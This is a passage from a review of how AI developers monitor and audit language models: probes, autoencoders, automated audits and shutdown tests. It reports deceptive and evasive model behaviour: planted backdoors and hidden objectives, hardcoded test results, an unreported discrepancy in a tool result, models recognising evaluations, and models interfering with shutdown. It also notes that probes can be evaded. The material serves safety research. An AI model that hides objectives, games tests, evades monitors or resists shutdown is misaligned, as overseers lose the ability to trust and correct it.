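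The results look weaker at the low false-alarm rates that a monitor needs. When the researchers allowed false alarms on 1 percent of low-stakes exchanges, their best probe caught 43 percent of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55 percent. If high-stakes exchanges were as rare as the event in the example above, only about half a percent of either monitor's alarms would be correct. High-stakes conversations are probably much more common than that, but neither monitor could safely block users on its own.

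Extra training on as few as 32 labeled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it significantly. With more examples, it outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers didn't give the language-model monitors this training, so the comparison favors the probe. Sending the exchanges with the most uncertain probe scores to a language model also helped. For most of the language models, the combination did better than either monitor alone.

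Researchers have also used probes to detect deception. According to McKenzie and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reliably detected strategic deception across diverse datasets. Labels are harder to get for deception than for dangerous requests. A false answer is deceptive only if the model has the right information and misleads the user anyway, and the text may not show whether that happened.

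A related use is to catch a backdoored model when it is about to misbehave. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) cites *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) as an example. Researchers had planted the backdoors in those models, so the result doesn't show that the same probes would detect deception that arose during ordinary training.

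### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues found that the plain linear probe, which averages its scores over the prompt, failed almost completely on long inputs. In a long prompt, the other tokens outweigh a short attack in the average. Suppose that 20 tokens of an attack score 6 each, all other tokens score −1, and the probe flags any prompt whose average is above zero. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is (120 − 80)/100 = 0.4, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens the average is almost −1, so the probe misses the attack.

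Taking the highest single score avoids the dilution, but a long harmless prompt has many chances to contain one misleading token. One probe of this kind caught every long attack but also flagged 44 percent of long harmless prompts. The researchers compromised by taking a weighted average of the scores in each ten-token window and using the highest average.

The table compares this windowed probe with the plain one and with three Gemini models prompted as text classifiers. Weighted error combines the errors on all the test sets, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

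| Monitor | Long attacks missed (%) | Long harmless prompts flagged (%) | Disguised attacks missed (%) | Weighted error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain linear probe | 99.1 | 0.5 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Windowed probe | 3.0 | 1.2 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55.4 | 0.2 | 41.8 | 3.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4 | 0.2 | 33.9 | 2.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 0.7 | 20.7 | 2.04 |

The windowed probe performed nearly as well as the two best language models at less than a ten-thousandth of their cost. It was better than both on long attacks but much worse than Flash on disguised ones, in which Gemini had rewritten the request as part of a story. It also wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of short, ordinary coding prompts.

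Using both monitors together gave a lower error than using either alone. The probe classified the clear cases and sent the rest, about 8 percent, to Flash. A combination could beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Google has since deployed probes informed by this work in the public version of Gemini.

The researchers fixed the long-prompt failure by understanding how the probe combined its scores, without having to learn how Gemini recognizes a cyberattack. Training on long prompts instead worked slightly better but was 22 times as expensive.

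### Anthropic's two-stage system

Anthropic's earlier defense against jailbreaks used only text classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this defense increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) moved most of the screening to a linear probe that reads every layer of Claude as it generates text.

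They calculated that such a probe on a 27-billion-weight model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. They trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens so that a single odd word wouldn't cause an alarm. On about 7,000 saved jailbreak attempts, the probe did better than their smallest text classifier and almost as well as one built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

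In the final system, the probe sends suspicious exchanges to the Haiku classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determines the outcome. The next table compares this system with three designs that use only text classifiers. "Serious failures" are jailbreaks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused (%) |
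|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and response | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050 |

The probe cut computation to about a fortieth of what the single classifier needed. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it sent 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage. The system would have refused 0.05 percent of all exchanges, which is fewer than one in a hundred of those sent on. The last three failure rates are based on two, five and one failures, too few to show that the probe made the system safer.

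The probe's errors were less correlated with the text classifiers' errors than those classifiers' errors were with one another. This is probably why averaging the probe's score with a text classifier's score caught more jailbreaks than either monitor did alone. The result is somewhat surprising, because Anthropic trained the probe on labels from a text classifier.

### A signal the model may not use

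Neither company had to show that its model uses the information the probe reads. A signal can be useful for monitoring even if it is a by-product that the model does not use.

Monitoring can require less than causal localization. Antoun and colleagues found an attention feature in a Gaperon model that detected a backdoor's trigger. Ablating the feature didn't disable the backdoor, but an engineer could still have used it as an alarm, as long as it kept appearing whenever the trigger did.

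The correlation between a signal and misbehavior may break in new conditions, and a monitor trained on that signal will miss any misbehavior that occurs without it. McKenzie and colleagues also warn that attackers can design inputs to evade a linear probe, although this often requires access to the model's weights. Causal experiments could help predict when a correlation will break, but the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic relied on varied test data and simulated attacks.

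Not everyone agrees that a probe counts as interpretability. Samuel Marks, whose group developed SHIFT, would call a probe an ordinary baseline if the engineer uses its output without examining its direction.

### Do readable features make sturdier monitors?

An ordinary probe can use every activation in a layer, including ones that predict the label only by coincidence. Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoder features would help. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on coincidental correlations, so it should hold up better when the data changes.

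Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks using activations from Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they trained a probe on the autoencoder features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them. They then compared several kinds of probe and kept whichever did best on validation data. Including the autoencoder probes among the options slightly lowered average test performance. It brought no meaningful gain when training data was scarce or unbalanced, and with mislabeled data an autoencoder probe did no better than an ordinary one.

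The researchers also changed the test data in eight tasks, for example by translating the text or altering people's names. The autoencoder probes often did worse than ordinary ones. One feature identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when they translated the examples into French. The feature's label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that it responded mainly to English.

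*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes these results as "substantially more negative" than the team's earlier ones, partly because the baselines were stronger. When autoencoder probes could use the whole text and ordinary probes only the last token, the autoencoder probes won on 19.6 percent of the tasks tested. That fell to 8.7 percent when the ordinary probes could use the whole text too.

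Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion about detecting harmful requests. They trained probes on one collection of requests and jailbreaks and tested them on another. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. Probes that used a handful of autoencoder features did almost perfectly on data similar to their training data but transferred less well, though the team had expected them to transfer better. The result was one reason the team later changed its research strategy.

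The autoencoders may have missed the right concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, even though they explained about 71 percent of the variation. But Marks doubts that even perfect features would make a probe much more robust if a training procedure chose among them automatically. Marks thinks a fair test of interpretability would have a person approve or reject features by their meaning, as in SHIFT.

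Kantamneni and colleagues tried something close to this, but used a language model instead of a person to read descriptions of eight features and rank them by relevance to the task. On two of three tasks, keeping only the top-ranked feature raised AUROC on the changed data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the change in data had lowered it.

### Finding out what a probe has learned

Readable features were more useful for finding mistakes in the training data. While building their monitor, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. A probe trained on this data could have learned to treat questions as safe, so the team corrected the formatting before training its final probes. Readable features therefore contributed to the ordinary probe's excellent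 score.

Researchers can sometimes find a misleading cue in a dataset without an autoencoder. Kantamneni and colleagues used one on a dataset of human and AI-written text and found a feature that responded mostly to periods, which ended the AI texts more often than the human ones. They found the same problem by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looking at where it scored highest. With both methods, a person had to recognize that punctuation was the wrong cue.

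McKenzie and colleagues wrote difficult examples themselves and found that their probe relied on surface cues. It marked a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after they deleted the word "emergency". Phrases such as "responsible money laundering" could also make it mark high-stakes text as low-stakes.

The same kind of check can help someone review an alarm. For each word, McKenzie and colleagues displayed how strongly it suggested high stakes and how much weight the probe gave it. In one prompt about a jammer, the word "jammer" suggested high stakes, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and returned a low score. A reviewer can see from these numbers why the probe missed the example, but not how the language model itself processed the request.

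None of these checks help with an event that nobody thought to define. McKenzie and colleagues note that engineers must choose in advance which concepts to monitor and collect examples of each, and that any risk they overlook goes unmonitored. A monitor that described the model's state in ordinary language might reveal something no probe was trained to detect.

### Putting activations into words

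Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to write such descriptions. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector and describes it in a few short paragraphs. Another copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is accurate, as measured by

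variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8 on this measure, where 1 is perfect.

The researchers used the descriptions to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognized that it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and had a language model search the descriptions for signs of this. It found them in more than 5 percent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never mentioned a test. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic either lowered the rate of these signs or left it unchanged. This suggests that the descriptions track something real, although a rate of 20 percent wouldn't mean that the model assigns a 20 percent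 probability to being in a test.

However, many of the specific claims in the descriptions are false. For the Opus 4.6 version, *how robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64 percent of claims about general themes were plausible, compared with 28 percent for names and other entities and 24 percent for details. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75 percent of the claims from each. In one example, from an autoencoder they had trained themselves, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

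The same descriptions still carried a lot of information. A language model given only a description from one of the released autoencoders picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. Training rewards whatever helps the reconstructor, and an invented name may help if it resembles the real one. Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims and bad writing both increased as reconstruction improved. Their own training method, which rewards descriptions for narrowing the range of possible activations, limited the increase but did not eliminate it.

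A good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment that started an autoencoder on deliberately false descriptions of the text. After training, it explained 68 percent of the variance, compared with 70 percent for a normal one, but 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. One possible reason is that the false descriptions still quoted the last token correctly, which may be enough for a fairly good reconstruction. The experiment used a small model, and even the normal version made far more false claims than Anthropic's did.

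All these checks compare a description with the text that the model was reading. A monitor would need claims about the model's own state, such as "it suspects a test", which are harder to check. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) also warns that descriptions from earlier methods of this type may reflect the input text, which anyone could read directly, or the describing model's own knowledge. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that readers mistake such a description for the model's testimony, when it is another system's interpretation after the fact.

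Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur across neighboring tokens and confirming them by other means. In one case, a coding tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate analysis of which features influenced the output supported this. A probe for misreported results might have flagged the exchange, but it wouldn't have suggested where 491 came from.

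The computation required also limits the method to a few selected exchanges. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing 50 activations from each of the 1,090 alarms in the earlier example would take about 27 million tokens. Describing every token in a million exchanges would be impractical. But sampling can miss relevant passages. On a test that tempted Claude to commit blackmail, the descriptions showed awareness of the test less often than Claude's own words did, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens seldom fell on the passage where Claude mentioned it.

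## Searching for a fault nobody has described

Causal localization starts from a behavior that an engineer can measure. To trace a fact, the engineer might measure the probability that the model answers "Seattle", and to trace a backdoor, how often a trigger produces the attacker's response. Without such a behavior, the engineer can't score an ablation, so no component stands out from the others. Probes need a named event too. But a company about to release a model also wants to know about faults that nobody has named. Researchers call the search for these faults an alignment audit.

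An audit produces a description, so it seems to need human-readable findings. But a readable account of what a model does, and when, is much less than an explanation of the mechanism behind that behavior.

### From a suspicion to a report

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built CHIVE, an automated pipeline that uses language models to carry out a whole audit. One case involved Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, and a short piece of code.

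1. **Generate hypotheses.** A language model read 30 responses to each prompt and flagged unexpected behavior. Gemma had described a function that produces random whole numbers. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9.
2. **Gather evidence.** An auditor can collect more outputs, read the model's written reasoning, or look at its activations. Here the code itself offered a clue, because the function's two parameters had the names "max" and "min". Gemma might have been relying on the names instead of the arithmetic.
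3. **Confirm by intervention.** The pipeline renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else. The error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. Steering or ablation could serve the same purpose when the suspected cause is an internal state.
4. **Report.** The report gives the behavior, its likely cause and the experiments, so that someone can decide whether the fault matters and how to fix it.

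The third step is causal, but it could begin only after the first two had produced a suspicion stated in words. The final report identifies a cause in the prompt and doesn't locate any component. Such an investigation costs one or two dollars in fees for the investigating model.

### Rediscovering planted triggers

Auditing methods are hard to score on real models because nobody knows all their faults. Researchers therefore usually plant a fault and test whether someone who doesn't know about it can find it. In an influential early example, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 backdoors in the image classifier ResNet-50. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the classifier answer "bullfrog". Four were styles that covered the whole image, such as wood grain. The other four were ordinary objects,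 such as a fork, which could make it answer "cicada".

They first tried 16 attribution tools, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the classifier's answer. The tools had a large advantage because the researchers gave them images that already contained a trigger patch and only checked whether they highlighted it. Most still struggled to beat an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes and doesn't use the classifier at all.

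Feature-synthesis tools generate pictures that push the classifier toward a chosen answer, in the hope that the pictures will resemble the trigger. They don't need an image that contains the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested nine such tools, two of which were new. They showed the pictures to 1,000 people, who had to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5 percent of the time. The table gives the percentage who chose correctly, averaged over the triggers of each type.

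| Pictures shown | Patches | Styles | Objects | All triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images that most excite the output neuron for the wrong answer | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patches made with an image generator (the best single tool) | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Pictures from all nine tools | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The synthesis tools were far more useful than the attribution tools, but even the full set helped people less than half the time and failed completely on styles. The best single tool came from research on attacking classifiers. Some tools made pictures for neurons inside the network, which is closer to studying its components, and others made them for the output neuron. The pictures for inner neurons worked clearly worse with one of the two drawing methods and no better with the other.

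The pictures in this experiment were useful only if people could recognize what they showed, such as a fork. But the test left out the hardest part of an audit, because the researchers had set the tools to look for a particular wrong answer, and the correct trigger was always among the eight options.

### Hidden behavior in language models

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a real audit. The researchers trained a language model to please the reward models that score answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who knew nothing of the objective then investigated the model, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench*. The auditing techniques included reading sparse autoencoder features, getting the model to write the user's next message, and having it continue raw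 text outside the chat format. Teams could also search a dataset that contained a small share of plainly suspicious documents from the training that planted the objective. An investigator of a real model may have no such documents, and the autoencoder alone can't explain why three teams succeeded.

Human audits are hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer can't take part again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 behaviors in Llama-3.3-70B, including flattery, invented citations and a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behavior, they made four versions of the model. They trained two on example conversations and two on documents describing the behavior, and in each pair, one version was trained more strongly not to confess to it.

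The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most conditions the investigator also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The table gives the average success rate over all 56 models, with 16 attempts on each.

| Extra tool | Reads or changes internals? | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5 |
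| Continuing raw text, many generated prompts | No | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's next message, many generated prompts | No | 53.2 |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, many generated prompts | No | 51.6 |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9 |
| Steering toward honesty | Yes | 22.3 |

The three best tools all use a second language model to write varied prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, these techniques did no better than plain chat. Continuing raw text worked best on models trained on documents, which suggests that the technique's advantage depends partly on how the researchers planted the behavior.

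Tools that use the model's internals helped only on the easiest group, models trained on documents and given weaker training against confessing. On these models, average success rose from 40.2 percent with plain chat to 46.9 percent across five such tools. On models with stronger training against confessing, the same tools lowered success by almost four points. Honesty steering did the most harm, because steered models often confessed to misbehavior they didn't have, and the investigator followed the false leads.

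Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average but helped a lot in one case. A document-trained model was skeptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and plain chat revealed this in only 1 of 16 attempts. After reading autoencoder features about regulation and criticism of government, the investigator asked about AI policy and found the skepticism in 8 of 16 attempts. Generated prompts did better still, succeeding in 15 of 16 attempts for two of the three techniques.

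In another case, the features were readable but still didn't help. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the hidden behavior, but the investigator kept asking generic coding questions. A correct label narrows the search to a subject, but the auditor still has to guess what is wrong.

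### Are planted faults too easy to read?

Even these results may overstate how well the internal tools work. Training a model on a small set of unusual examples can leave strong traces of the subject in its activations, even on unrelated prompts. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* with 61 small models that each had one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. If the internal tools measured only the quirk, the training method should have made little difference to their results.

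How a model learned the quirk made a large difference. A tool could identify the quirk easily in one model and hardly at all in another that behaved the same way. The quirk was often harder to identify in models that learned it during a normal stage of training than in models given it afterwards, which is the usual way to build test cases. It was generally much harder still to identify in models that learned it by imitating another model's answers. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results.

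CHIVE collects odd behavior that models already show on real users' prompts, rather than planting it. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked it to predict whether the change would substantially alter the behavior. In some runs it could also consult one of three tools that read activations: sparse autoencoders, the natural language autoencoders described earlier, or activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

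None of the tools improved the predictions. For Gemma, the change in AUROC was between −0.012 and +0.004 at every setting tried, and no change was distinguishable from zero. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not benefit either, so a weak investigator is unlikely to explain the result. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behavior but hardly ever connected them. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions contained an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the changes that did alter the behavior.

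This is strong evidence against reading activations to explain a behavior that an auditor can already see in a transcript. It is weaker evidence about whether reading activations helps find the behavior in the first place. It doesn't cover steering or activation patching, which Karvonen and colleagues excluded because intervening on the model would come close to running the experiment that Claude was supposed to predict.

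### A model that recognized its tests

The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main example in the DeepMind team's case for pragmatism, did involve intervening. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes testing the model in 100 invented scenarios that gave it a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. It misbehaved in none of them, whereas the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 had done so in about 11 percent. But in more than 80 percent of the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 remarked that the situation looked like a test, so its good behavior might not carry over to real use.

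The suspicion came partly from the model's own text, which mentioned tests more often as training went on. It also came from a sparse autoencoder, which Anthropic used to find the features that had strengthened most between an early version of the model and the final one. On two sets of misbehavior tests, the feature that grew most responded to false or fabricated content and promoted words such as "fake" and "suspicious". The same rankings included features for word fragments and for colons in data files. A language model had written most of the feature labels, but people picked out the features that mattered and relabeled them.

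The researchers then subtracted 14 directions that might represent this recognition. Ten were autoencoder features with labels such as "fictional content". Four came from pairs of prompts. One pair contrasted an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with an AI having a conversation. Subtracting any of these directions made the model mention tests less often. For most directions, the model misbehaved in 0 to 5 percent of the scenarios, and the highest rate was 8 to 9 percent. Subtracting ten random autoencoder features at the same strength produced no misbehavior.

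The figure of about 8 percent is therefore the highest result from 14 directions, not an estimate of the model's true rate of misbehavior. The effect also depended on the test. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, misbehavior rose from zero to a few percent at most, and on a test about financial crimes it stayed at zero. The random control is less informative for the prompt-pair directions because the researchers had not matched those directions to the features in size.

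The DeepMind team's doubt about side effects applies here, since subtracting a direction might directly weaken the model's ethical restraint. Anthropic says it doesn't understand the mechanism, so its main reply depends on knowing roughly what the directions mean. The prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct, and the chosen features don't appear to encode ethics. This makes a direct effect on ethical restraint less likely but doesn't rule it out.

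The sparse autoencoder contributed more to the suspicion than to the intervention. It showed that the model's internal signs of recognizing a test had grown during training, including on prompts the model had not yet answered. Subtracting its directions worked no better than subtracting directions obtained from a pair of prompts, and most of the model's answers already stated the idea behind those prompts.

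### When reading the model's reasoning is enough

Another alarming result could be explained without looking inside the model. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, had reported that some models interfere with attempts to shut them down, which might suggest a drive to survive. Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated a version of the same test in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to fetch and solve a series of math problems. Partway through, a message warned that fetching the next problem would shut down the machine. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model fetched that problem immediately.

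| Instructions about shutdown | Compliance in 1,000 runs (%) |
|---|---|
| None in advance | 7 |
| A shutdown warning may appear, and the model must comply | 84 |
| Complying takes priority over every other instruction | 100 |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100 |

The team got from the second row to the third by reading what Gemini wrote before it acted. Whenever Gemini failed to comply, it had written that it needed to finish the math task or save its progress. In 89 percent of the failures in the second row, it had also written that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. The team therefore suspected a conflict between two instructions, and removed it by stating which took priority. They also tried removing the conflict by asking for the shutdown only after the math was done, and Gemini again complied every time.

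As in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, a readable clue suggested a cause, and an intervention tested it. Here the clue was in the model's written reasoning and the intervention was an extra sentence in the prompt, so there was no reason to use activations.

The experiment settled what was causing Gemini's behavior in this setting, but not whether models in general resist shutdown. One commenter on the post objected that a model which avoids shutdown in order to finish its task is already following the dangerous line of reasoning, and that a clear instruction may only outweigh that reasoning. Clear instructions also don't always work. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of trials despite an explicit instruction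 not to.

### Who has to read the findings?

In all these audits, the useful finding was a statement in ordinary language about what the model did and what triggered it. None of the successful audits depended on an explanation of how components worked together to produce the behavior. The evidence therefore supports a need for findings that somebody can understand well enough to turn into a test or a repair, but it doesn't show that those findings have to come from inside the model.

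AI can do most of this work in place of a person. In 2023, Casper and colleagues tried replacing their human participants with CLIP, a model that matches images with text, but the people did much better. By 2026, language models were proposing hypotheses, designing experiments and writing the reports in both CHIVE and *AuditBench*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, suggests that a model would have difficulty hiding deception from a capable enough agent with a wide range of tools, though it notes that current tools for examining a model's internals haven't clearly helped such agents.

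Language models may also be good enough at guessing causes that the internal tools add few new ideas. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four cases in which researchers had used a natural language autoencoder to find the cause of an odd behavior. In one case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. They described only the behavior to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. For every case and both models, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts, and usually in all 10. The hard part is then choosing among plausible causes, which requires experiments.

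But a guess about causes has to start from a behavior, and people still had to judge which behaviors deserved attention. Flagging unexpected responses took more manual work than any other step in CHIVE. Given only written criteria, the language model kept flagging uninteresting behavior, and too few kinds of it. The researchers had to review its choices repeatedly and supply examples of what they considered worth investigating. Those examples reflect the researchers' idea of a fault. An automated auditor can apply that idea to far more text than a person could read, but it will miss any kind of fault that looks normal to both it and the people who set it up.

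### When the search finds nothing

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden fault, and that an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit comes back clean, the remaining chance of a fault is

(0.1 × miss rate) / (0.1 × miss rate + 0.9)

The best tool in *AuditBench* succeeded 58 percent of the time, so a clean result from it would lower the chance of a fault from 10 to about 4.5 percent. On the hardest group of models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 percent. A clean result there would lower the chance only to about 8 percent. Both success rates are generous, because an attempt counted as a success if any of ten guesses was right. An auditor of a real model would have to work out which of the ten to believe.

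The miss rate for a real model is unknown. Benchmarks measure the rate on planted faults, and Szablewski and colleagues' results show that it can change greatly with the training method even when the behavior stays the same. Rare faults are also easy to miss. CHIVE investigates only behavior that occurs in at least 30 percent of responses to a prompt, and about nine times in ten, a test of 1,000 random prompts would miss a fault that appears on one prompt in 10,000.

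Internal tools can miss a fault because it isn't active when someone looks. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to keep a secret and then tried to extract it. Reading the models' internals worked better than reading their ordinary answers but less well than the best prompting methods. When an auditor asks about the secret directly, the model can refuse without using the secret, so its activations may not contain it. An auditor who read them then would find nothing, although the model could still act on the secret in another conversation.

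Anthropic compared early and final versions of Sonnet 4.5 and found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had changed, but the company cautions that this doesn't rule deception out. Such a search can find only features that the autoencoder has learned, that someone has labeled correctly, and that the test prompts activate.

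## Testing interpretability methods against engineering baselines

A tool that reads activations may find a hidden behavior, but an engineer also needs to know whether writing more test prompts would have found it sooner. The engineering baseline for a job is the best ordinary method for doing it, such as prompting, fine-tuning or magnitude pruning. A poorly tuned baseline makes an interpretability method look better than it is, and an unsuitable test can make the method look worse.

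### How to run a fair comparison

1. Name the job and the measure of success before running anything. "Cut harmful answers below 1 percent without refusing ordinary questions" is a job, while "find the refusal mechanism" is not. Fixing the measure early stops researchers from choosing whichever one later favors their method.
2. Choose the strongest ordinary method and tune it as carefully as the new one. This rules out a win over a neglected competitor. Sparse autoencoder probes, for example, lost over half their wins once ordinary probes could also read the whole text.
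3. Match the data, the computing power and the access to the model. Otherwise a gain may come from extra labeled examples or longer training. Access depends on the user, since a customer who can only send prompts can't steer activations at all.
4. Add a random-component control, which tests whether the choice of components mattered. The random version needs its own tuning, which Wang and Veitch gave it and Guo and colleagues did not.
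5. Measure what else changed, including general ability, related knowledge and willingness to answer harmless questions. A method can remove almost any behavior by wrecking the model.
6. Test on inputs unlike those used to build the method, such as reworded, translated or much longer ones. This rules out a fix that works only for one prompt format. If the job is to remove knowledge, the engineer should also run a relearning test.

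### An invented comparison

Suppose a shop's language model keeps recommending a heater that the manufacturer has recalled. An engineer uses activation patching to find the 5 percent of components with the most effect on the recommendation, then trains only those components so that the model stops recommending the heater. The figures in this table are invented. The random row gives the average and range for ten random selections of components, each tuned separately.

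| Method | Recommends heater, familiar questions (%) | Recommends heater, reworded questions (%) | Other answers correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 80 | 78 | 90 |
| Training the located components | 6 | 21 | 88 |
| Training random components | 7 (4–10) | 20 (15–26) | 88 (87–89) |
| Training all weights | 3 | 12 | 87 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 5 | 9 | 90 |

Training random components works just as well as training the ones selected by patching, so the improvement came from the training, and the choice of components added nothing that these tests can detect. If the engineer reported only the first two rows, the edit would look like strong evidence that patching had found the right place to intervene.

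The patching result may still be correct. The located components may well produce the recommendation in the unedited model, even though training other parts of the model can override them. Localization could also still help on another test. For example, if the shop later retrains the model on old sales material, the recommendation might return sooner after one edit than after another.

Ten random selections are also rather few. If the located components were no better than random ones, they would still beat all ten by luck about one time in 11. With n random selections the chance is 1/(n + 1), so the engineer would need 19 to reduce it to 5 percent.

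For the shop, the instruction is the best choice. It does nearly as well as full training on familiar questions and better on reworded ones, and it doesn't change the other answers. But if the shop gave customers the weights, they could delete the instruction, and full training would become the baseline that other methods have to outperform.

### Steering against prompting

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, applied much of this procedure to steering. They took 500 concepts for each of four test settings, using two layers in each of two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A method had to make the model answer ordinary instructions while working in a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it addressed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

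score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is also 0, so a method gets no credit for making the model repeat the bridge's name and ignore the question.

For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote an instruction for each concept. The methods that needed training used the same 144 examples per concept, although some used only the half that contained the concept. The researchers tried each steering method at 14 strengths, chose the best strength on half of the test instructions and reported its score on the other half. They also used AUROC to measure how well methods detected text containing the concept.

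| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trains small changes to activations) | 0.741 | – |
| Fine-tuning all weights (2B model only) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (trains one direction to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
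| Autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Prompting's lead came mostly from the larger model, where it scored about 1.07 and LoReFT about 0.77. On the smaller model they were nearly equal. Simple methods that use activations did slightly better than prompting at detection. But a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so the machine-written test passages must have been fairly easy to tell apart by vocabulary.

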